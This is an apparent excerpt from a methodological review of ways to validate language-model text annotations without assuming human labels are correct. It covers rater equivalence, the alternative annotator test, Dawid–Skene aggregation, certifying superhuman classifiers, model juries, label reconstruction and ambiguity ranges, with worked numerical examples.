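Bisbee and Spirling found in simulations that misclassification seldom overturns conclusions. Their simulations start with an evenly split yes/no label, used as a predictor, and with errors unrelated to the outcome or anything else in the regression. An error rate of 20% then shrinks the coefficient to 60% of its true size, or to about half if only a quarter of the true labels are yes. A researcher would underestimate the effect but, with enough data, would still detect it and get its direction right.

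Random errors like these also produce few false positives in a simple comparison, because shrinking a difference of zero still leaves zero. When Baumann and colleagues had a computer assign labels at random, only 8% of the tests gave false positives, but 93% of the real differences disappeared. Language models gave about four times as many false positives. Either their errors depended on which group a text belonged to, or the human labels had missed real differences that the models found. The false-positive rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

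The two studies also measure errors differently. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong whenever it crosses the 5% significance threshold, and they found far more errors among results close to that threshold. A coefficient that shrinks from 4 to 2.8 might count as a wrong conclusion by that measure in a small dataset, but as modest damage in one of Bisbee and Spirling's simulations.

Bisbee and Spirling then relaxed their assumptions and tested a correction that needs only the model's false positive and false negative rates, both estimated from a gold-standard sample. The correction removed most of the bias when errors were random, but could fail or exaggerate the effect when they weren't.

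Their real examples suggest that errors often aren't random. The three GPT models missed 34 to 42% of the social media posts that people had called offensive, but wrongly flagged only about 15% of the rest. In the data on politicians' parties, mistakes were about equally likely for both parties but were related to other outcomes, such as how much American senators tweeted about Covid-19. A study of party differences in attention to Covid-19 could therefore produce wrong results even if the model seldom misidentifies a senator's party.

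Bisbee and Spirling therefore recommend checking a gold-standard sample for errors that cluster on one side of a comparison. This is straightforward for labels such as a senator's party, because the true answer is on record. But if the label is offensiveness, researchers can't tell from the sample whether the model is biased against one group or the annotators are more lenient towards it. Correcting the model to match the annotators gives the right answer only if the model is biased.

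## Ways to judge a classifier without presuming that people are right

Correcting a model's results with human labels recovers what people would have found, including any mistakes they share. Researchers have also proposed methods that don't assume the human labels are correct. Each makes another assumption instead, and its results can mislead when that assumption is false.

### How many people a classifier is worth

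Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, treat people as a group to compare the classifier with. Their measure, rater equivalence, is the number of human annotators whose combined labels would do as well as the classifier. It needs several human labels for each text:

1. Set one person's labels aside and score the classifier by how well it predicts them.
2. Combine the labels of one, two, three or more of the other people, and score each of these panels against the same person.
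3. Repeat with other people set aside, and average the scores.
4. Find the panel size that scores as well as the classifier.

Suppose that on every text 70% of people prefer one label and 30% the other. Two people then agree on 58% of texts. The majority vote of three people matches another person on 61%, and the majority vote of five on 63%. A classifier that matches people on 62% falls between panels of four and five people, so its rater equivalence is between four and five. A classifier that always gives the more popular label matches people on 70%, which no panel reaches, so its rater equivalence is infinite.

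Many evaluations score a classifier against a majority vote instead of each person's judgment. If 60% of people would call each comment in a collection abusive, a classifier that labels every comment abusive would agree with 60% of individual judgments but with nearly every majority vote of a large panel. The majority-vote score therefore hides the 40% of people who disagree.

Resnick and colleagues applied their measure to three published datasets. A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was as informative as 7.6 people, after they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack. A classifier that rated the credibility of news events was as informative as 0.48 of a person, which is equivalent to having one person rate roughly half of the events. Votes on Reddit predicted which of two images people would prefer about as well as 2.4 people could,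 although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

The figure depends on how the researcher combines the panel's labels. With a cruder method, the Reddit votes appeared to match a panel of 11.4 people, because that method discarded much of the information in the panel's labels.

Rater equivalence assumes the aim is to predict people's judgments. That is reasonable when the judgments are all legitimate, but not when each text has a correct label that people often miss. If a confusing rule leads 80% of annotators to the same wrong label on every text, a classifier that is always right matches an annotator's label only 20% of the time and looks worse than any panel.

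Resnick and colleagues prove that when a hidden correct label exists and every mistake does equal harm, no panel size guarantees the score that the true labels would give. A panel of three can rank two classifiers wrongly when a single person would rank them correctly. The researchers advise obtaining true labels in such cases, for example from a later biopsy. They think these cases are uncommon, because a concept whose true value nobody can observe is usually subjective. That is debatable when a codebook defines the correct label. Under the students' codebook, "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0 for specificity whatever the annotators answer, and no later event will confirm it.

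### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for researchers who only want to know whether a model can replace human annotators. The test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires at least three people to have labelled the same 50 to 100 texts.

The researcher leaves one person out and checks, text by text, how many of the remaining people chose that person's label and how many chose the model's. Two shares summarise the comparison. One is the share of texts on which the model matches the remaining people at least as well as the person does, and the other is the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both. The model beats this person if

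model's share > person's share − ε

by more than chance would explain. The allowance ε reflects the extra cost of human labels. The researcher repeats the comparison for each person, adjusts for having run several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them.

A model can therefore pass while doing slightly worse than the people it replaces. Suppose ε is 0.2 and, out of 100 texts, the model does at least as well as each of three people on 82, while each person does at least as well as the model on 88. The model trails by six points, which is significantly less than the 20 allowed, so it passes. Whoever sets ε is judging how much accuracy the savings are worth.

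Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all since superseded, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting technique. This is a fairly low bar, since they tried several models and four prompting techniques on each dataset.

The test assumes that the remaining annotators' collective answer approximates the correct label, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. If the annotators share a misreading, a model that avoids it will score lower than every annotator who makes it. Passing the test can justify hiring fewer annotators, but it can't show that either the model or the annotators are right.

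### Treating every annotator as fallible

The method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 gives no annotator a privileged position. It assumes that every text has a true label that nobody sees, and that each annotator, human or model, has a characteristic pattern of errors. One annotator might miss a third of the yeses but rarely mislabel a no. A computer starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

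1. Estimate each annotator's error rates from the current guess.
2. Use those error rates to update the probability of each possible label for each text, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.

It stops when the estimates settle.

A simpler version of the calculation shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose each annotator is equally accurate on yeses and noes, with accuracy p, and that their mistakes are independent. For any two annotators,

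2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Three annotators give three equations of this kind and three unknown accuracies. Suppose a model agrees with one person on 81.5% of texts and with another on 77%, and the two people agree with each other on 71%. The left-hand sides are 0.63, 0.54 and 0.42. For the model,

(2p − 1)² = 0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42 = 0.81

so 2p − 1 is 0.9 and the model is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 85% and 80% for the two people. It uses no true labels, and it would have favoured a person if the agreement figures had been different.

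Two annotators alone give one equation with two unknowns, so the researcher needs other information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two models' labels in this way, with 400 human labels as the starting point.

The method fails badly when annotators share mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of texts but make nearly all the same mistakes, so they agree on 95%. A person who is right on 90%, with unrelated mistakes, agrees with each model on 74%. The formula gives an estimated accuracy of 97% for each model and 75% for the person, so the most accurate annotator ranks last because the models share errors.

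*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case in which two of three models share mistakes. A researcher who assumes the models err independently would then choose the less probable label, even knowing each model's error rates exactly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language models often share training data and belong to the same families, so shared mistakes are a realistic worry.

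Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models share. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, each of which 100 people had labelled. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from the human majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

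effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

The models' majority vote was right on 72% of pairs. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for some pairs being harder than others. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with almost 100% for independent models. Across Kohli's datasets, the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting.

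Those figures depend on taking the human majority as correct, but the pairs come from a pool where only three of five people originally agreed on each pair. Some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a task where models chose the better of two answers, so disputed sentence pairs aren't the whole explanation.

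Later methods refine the Dawid–Skene approach without removing the problem. GLAD also estimates how difficult each text is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends using GLAD or Dawid–Skene when models agree poorly. But according to *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), GLAD still assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once difficulty is accounted for, and in Kohli's main analysis, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap. Adding people to a group of models should help if their mistakes differ from the models', but people who trained together on one codebook may collectively count for little more than one independent annotator.

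### Proving that a model beats the average person

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* examines whether agreement figures can prove that a model is more accurate than the average annotator when nobody knows the true labels. The proof sets an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the annotator's upper limit, the model is more accurate.

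For the upper limit, take two annotators with accuracies p₁ and p₂. They agree on every text that both label correctly, so their agreement is at least the probability that both are right. Assume that when one is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. The probability that both are right is then at least p₁ × p₂, and so

agreement ≥ p₁ × p₂

Now average this over all pairs of annotators, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves as a pair too. The right-hand side becomes the square of the average accuracy. Taking square roots gives

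average human accuracy ≤ √(average pairwise agreement)

If average agreement is 0.72, people are right at most 84.9% of the time on average.

For the lower limit, compare the model with the human majority label. Where the majority is right, the model agrees with it exactly when the model is right too. Where the majority is wrong, agreement means that the model has repeated the mistake. Assume that on those texts the model is right at least as often as it repeats the mistake. Then

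model's accuracy ≥ model's agreement with the majority label

A model that matches the majority on 88% of texts is therefore right on at least 88%, which is more than 84.9%.

The 84.9% upper limit leaves out annotators' agreement with themselves. The paper uses this shortcut, which becomes exact as the number of annotators grows, but the proof requires the self-pairs. With only three annotators, including them raises the limit to 90.2%, above the model's 88%. It would take six annotators to bring the limit below 88%. A researcher with three can instead use the limit from Grimmer and colleagues, (1 + agreement) / 2, which needs no assumption about how the annotators' mistakes are related. That limit is 86%, which the model still exceeds.

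Agreement in a sample also differs from agreement in the long run. The paper's simple rule allows for errors in both estimates and calculates

confidence = 1 − exp(−2N × tₕ²) − exp(−2N × tₘ²)

where N is the number of texts, and tₕ and tₘ are the margins of error allowed for the people and the model. The rule sets tₕ to half the gap between the two limits, here 0.0157, and adds it to the average agreement before taking the square root. The distance that remains between the two limits is tₘ, here 0.0222. With 1,000 texts, the confidence is 1 − 0.61 − 0.37, or about 2%. With 10,000 texts, it is 99%. The rule is cautious, so a less conservative calculation would need fewer texts, but a project with a few hundred labelled texts could rarely certify a lead of three points.

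The paper first tested the method on tasks with known answers, in which ten crowd workers per image picked the most common colour or shape among 20 to 40 objects. Both limits and both assumptions held. The assumption behind the lower limit came closest to failing for a weak classifier on the shape task. When the reference label was wrong, that classifier was right 58% of the time. But these classifiers had trained on computer-generated images, so they had little chance to learn the workers' mistakes.

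The next test used 10,000 sentence pairs from the SNLI collection, each labelled by five people. The estimated upper limit for people was 87.9%. A model from 2020 matched the majority label on 91.9% of pairs, and the paper reports 99.97% confidence that it beat the average annotator. Including the self-pairs raises the upper limit to 90.4%, and the same rule then gives only about 58% confidence.

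Neither percentage accounts for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. Mistakes that people share do little harm to the upper limit, because they raise agreement and make the limit harder to beat. They do much more harm to the lower limit. Suppose the majority label is wrong on ten of 100 texts, and a model matches it on 88, including seven of those ten. On a yes/no task, the model is right on only 84 texts, and the proof that it outperforms people no longer holds.

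The 2020 model was trained on human labels from the same collection, so it could easily have picked up the annotators' habits. A language model that follows a codebook hasn't been trained on the project's labels, but it has been trained on human writing and may be misled by the same sentences as the annotators. The paper recommends checking the assumptions on a small set of true labels where possible, but for most codebooks the closest substitute for true labels is another human judgment.

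Even a sound certificate shows only that the model beats the average annotator. A majority vote or a panel that discusses its labels may be more accurate than that, and the method does not show whether the model would beat either one.

### Letting models set the standard

Bisbee and Spirling's idea of using a leading model as the gold standard has been tried in at least two forms. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which presents a very large collection of web pages, judged its classifier against other language models. To justify this, it had six people label 1,150 documents, with three people labeling each half. Every person agreed more with two strong models than with the other people. This agreement shows only that the models' labels were typical, as it would for a model that always gives the majority's reading.

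In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) built ContentBench, a test whose labels come from three language models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short posts about academic research. They and Claude Opus 4.1 then sorted each post into one of five categories, such as genuine praise or sarcastic critique. Haman kept a post only if all three models gave it the same label, and personally checked all 1,000 final labels. Half of the posts were balanced across the categories. The other half were sarcastic posts that the model behind early ChatGPT had misread.

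Haman scored 59 cheaper models against these labels, and the ten best each matched 97% to 99.8% of them. Labelling 50,000 posts with any of the ten would have cost about $1 to $5. The model behind early ChatGPT matched only 80% of the labels on the balanced half.

The obvious objection to treating agreement among leading models as correct is that it is circular. A cheaper model scores well by resembling them, even when it repeats a mistake they all share, and the leading models can never be collectively wrong. Two of the three jurors also wrote the posts, and seven of the ten best cheaper models came from the same two companies as those jurors. That may reflect shared habits, although models from three other developers also scored above 98%.

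Haman answers that no single juror can determine a label, and that discarding disputed posts leaves only clear cases. Each post in the balanced half also had an intended category that the jury's label had to match, so agreement wasn't the only evidence. But Kohli's nine models could agree unanimously and still differ from most people, and dropping disputed items makes any test easier. Haman's personal check is useful, but Haman saw each post alongside its proposed label, and annotators who see a model's suggestion often adopt it.

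Haman describes the scores as agreement with a documented procedure on clear cases, not as proof that models equal trained human teams. On those terms, the test works well for showing which cheap models can replace expensive ones on posts like these. But it can't show whether the expensive models correctly identify sarcasm in real posts, which include the kind of difficult examples that were discarded from the test.

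### Rebuilding a text from its label

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve, looks for evidence in the text itself. If a label captures something real about a text, new texts written from that label should resemble the original. Hansen's procedure for checking a label such as "negative" is this:

1. A model labels the original text.
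2. The same model writes many new texts with that label, following a short description of the original's topic, length and style.
3. A separate program scores how similar in meaning the new texts are to the original.
4. The researcher rejects the label if the original is less similar to the new texts than 95% of texts written from that label would be.

A model could pass by accident if it wrote the same kind of text for every label, so Hansen adds two preliminary tests. In the backtranslation test, the model labels its own new texts, and at least 90% of its labels must match the ones it started from. In the separation test, texts written from different labels must clearly differ in meaning.

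Hansen first applied the procedure to five passages, including a bank's annual report and a Reddit comment. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's labels passed on all five when the choices were positive, neutral and negative. With a five-step scale, the two passages labelled "mostly negative" failed, because the model recovered that label from its own texts only 5 to 7% of the time. The procedure correctly rejected the label saying that the annual report discussed investments, but it also rejected a correct label saying that an earnings call discussed technology. Some results were very close, such as the annual report's "negative" label, which passed with a similarity of 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620.

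A larger test used two samples of 100 sentences from financial news. On sentences that had divided human annotators, 68% of the model's labels passed, compared with 82% on sentences that hadn't. Agreement with the human labels ranged from 65% to 92%. Where the model and the people differed, the people had always chosen "neutral". About half of the model's "positive" labels on these sentences passed, as did all of its "negative" ones. Hansen thinks many of these sentences could affect a company's share price, in which case the model was right. That is plausible, but it rests on Hansen's own reading of examples.

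In this test, the instructions for writing new sentences included the original sentence as a guide to style and topic, so the new sentences resemble the original whatever the label is. Hansen relies on the separation test to show that the label still makes enough difference.

Hansen admits that one kind of error would pass every test. Suppose a model labels positive texts as negative and negative texts as positive, and writes a positive text when asked for a negative one. The two mistakes cancel out, so the new texts resemble the original, the model recovers its own labels, and texts written from different labels remain distinct. Hansen considers this highly unlikely because both mistakes would have to occur systematically and in opposite directions.

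For positive and negative sentiment, it surely is. For a concept such as goal specificity, a model could pass all three tests with a single consistent misunderstanding. If it took "specific" to mean "contains a numeral", it would label plans containing numerals as specific and write such plans when asked for specific ones. Hansen argues that a model should be able to write what it can recognise, because it uses the same network for both tasks. If so, a misunderstanding in its labels is likely to appear in its writing as well.

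The method also has narrower limits. Models may refuse to write hate speech that they can recognise. Even an accurate label may have little effect on the similarity score if it concerns one phrase in a long text.

### Reporting a range instead of one label

All of these methods except rater equivalence look for one acceptable label per text, or can be used that way. Nakamura and colleagues, who found that people and models disagree about the same texts, propose a calculation that doesn't require a single label for each text. They leave the ambiguous texts unresolved and report every result that the defensible labels allow.

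Suppose 120 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous, and 264 of the other 880 are yeses. The share of yeses is 26.4% (264 / 1,000) if every ambiguous text is a no, and 38.4% ((264 + 120) / 1,000) if every one is a yes. The actual share lies between these two figures, and more annotators wouldn't narrow the range.

Reviewing every text for ambiguity would be expensive, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among models as a first estimate and correct it with a random sample that people review. Suppose the models' disagreement flags 150 of the 1,000 texts. People review a random 200 and find 24 ambiguous, while the models had flagged 30 of those 200. Each reviewed text stands for five, so the corrected estimate is 150 + 5 × (24 − 30) = 120. Design-based supervised learning uses the same kind of correction, but here people judge ambiguity as well as supplying labels.

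The range for a difference between groups can be much wider. Suppose the 1,000 texts come equally from two parties, with 60 ambiguous texts each. Among the clear texts, the first party has 150 yeses and the second has 114. If the first party's ambiguous texts all count as no and the second's all count as yes, the first party's share of yeses is 4.8 points lower than the second's. If those labels are swapped, it is 19.2 points higher.

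Nakamura and colleagues found a similar result when they returned to the United Nations speeches on climate change. They estimated which countries present climate change as a security threat, using 4,525 passages and the 200 they had reviewed by hand. A regression on the models' labels and one corrected with human labels both gave fairly precise estimates. But when the ambiguous passages could take either label, an estimated effect could change sign.

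That standard is arguably too demanding. In the example with two parties, the first party falls behind only if a reader interprets its ambiguous texts strictly and the other party's generously. A reader who interpreted both parties' texts strictly, or both generously, would find the first party 7.2 points ahead. The extreme results are possible if the two parties' texts are ambiguous for different reasons, but researchers should check whether any consistent reading of the codebook would produce them.

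The method assumes that the labels on clear texts are right, or that people correct them in the reviewed sample. It also depends on identifying the ambiguous texts accurately, because flagging too many widens the range unnecessarily and missing some can make it too narrow. If much of the collection is ambiguous, the range may be too wide to answer the research question. In that case, Nakamura and colleagues recommend improving the codebook first.

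### Where human judgement remains

None of these methods removes people entirely, but they ask people for different things.

| Method | What people still supply |
|---|---|
| Rater equivalence | Several labels per text, and the decision that predicting those labels is the goal |
| Alternative annotator test | Labels from at least three people, and the allowance for cost |
| Dawid–Skene | A judgment about which annotators make independent mistakes, and sometimes starting labels |
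| Proof that a model beats the average person | Several labels per text, and the assumption that the model rarely repeats their mistakes |
| Jury of models | The categories, the choice of jurors and a check of the results |
| Rebuilding the text | Definitions and instructions for writing new texts |
| Range of results | Decisions about which texts are ambiguous |

Rater equivalence and the alternative annotator test depend most heavily on human labels, because both measure a classifier against people, even though neither treats any one person's label as correct. The Dawid–Skene method and a jury of models can work without human labels, but a researcher has to judge whether the models' errors are independent. Agreement between the models isn't enough to show this, because they may agree by making the same mistakes. A judge who compares labels without knowing their source, as in the study of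 teachers' messages, can provide outside evidence, though one judge's preferences may be no more reliable than one annotator's labels.

People also have to decide whether the codebook measures the right thing. Labels from the numeral rule could score well on most of these measures, but a researcher who knew what the study meant by a specific goal would see the problem after reading a few of the numbered plans that got top marks.
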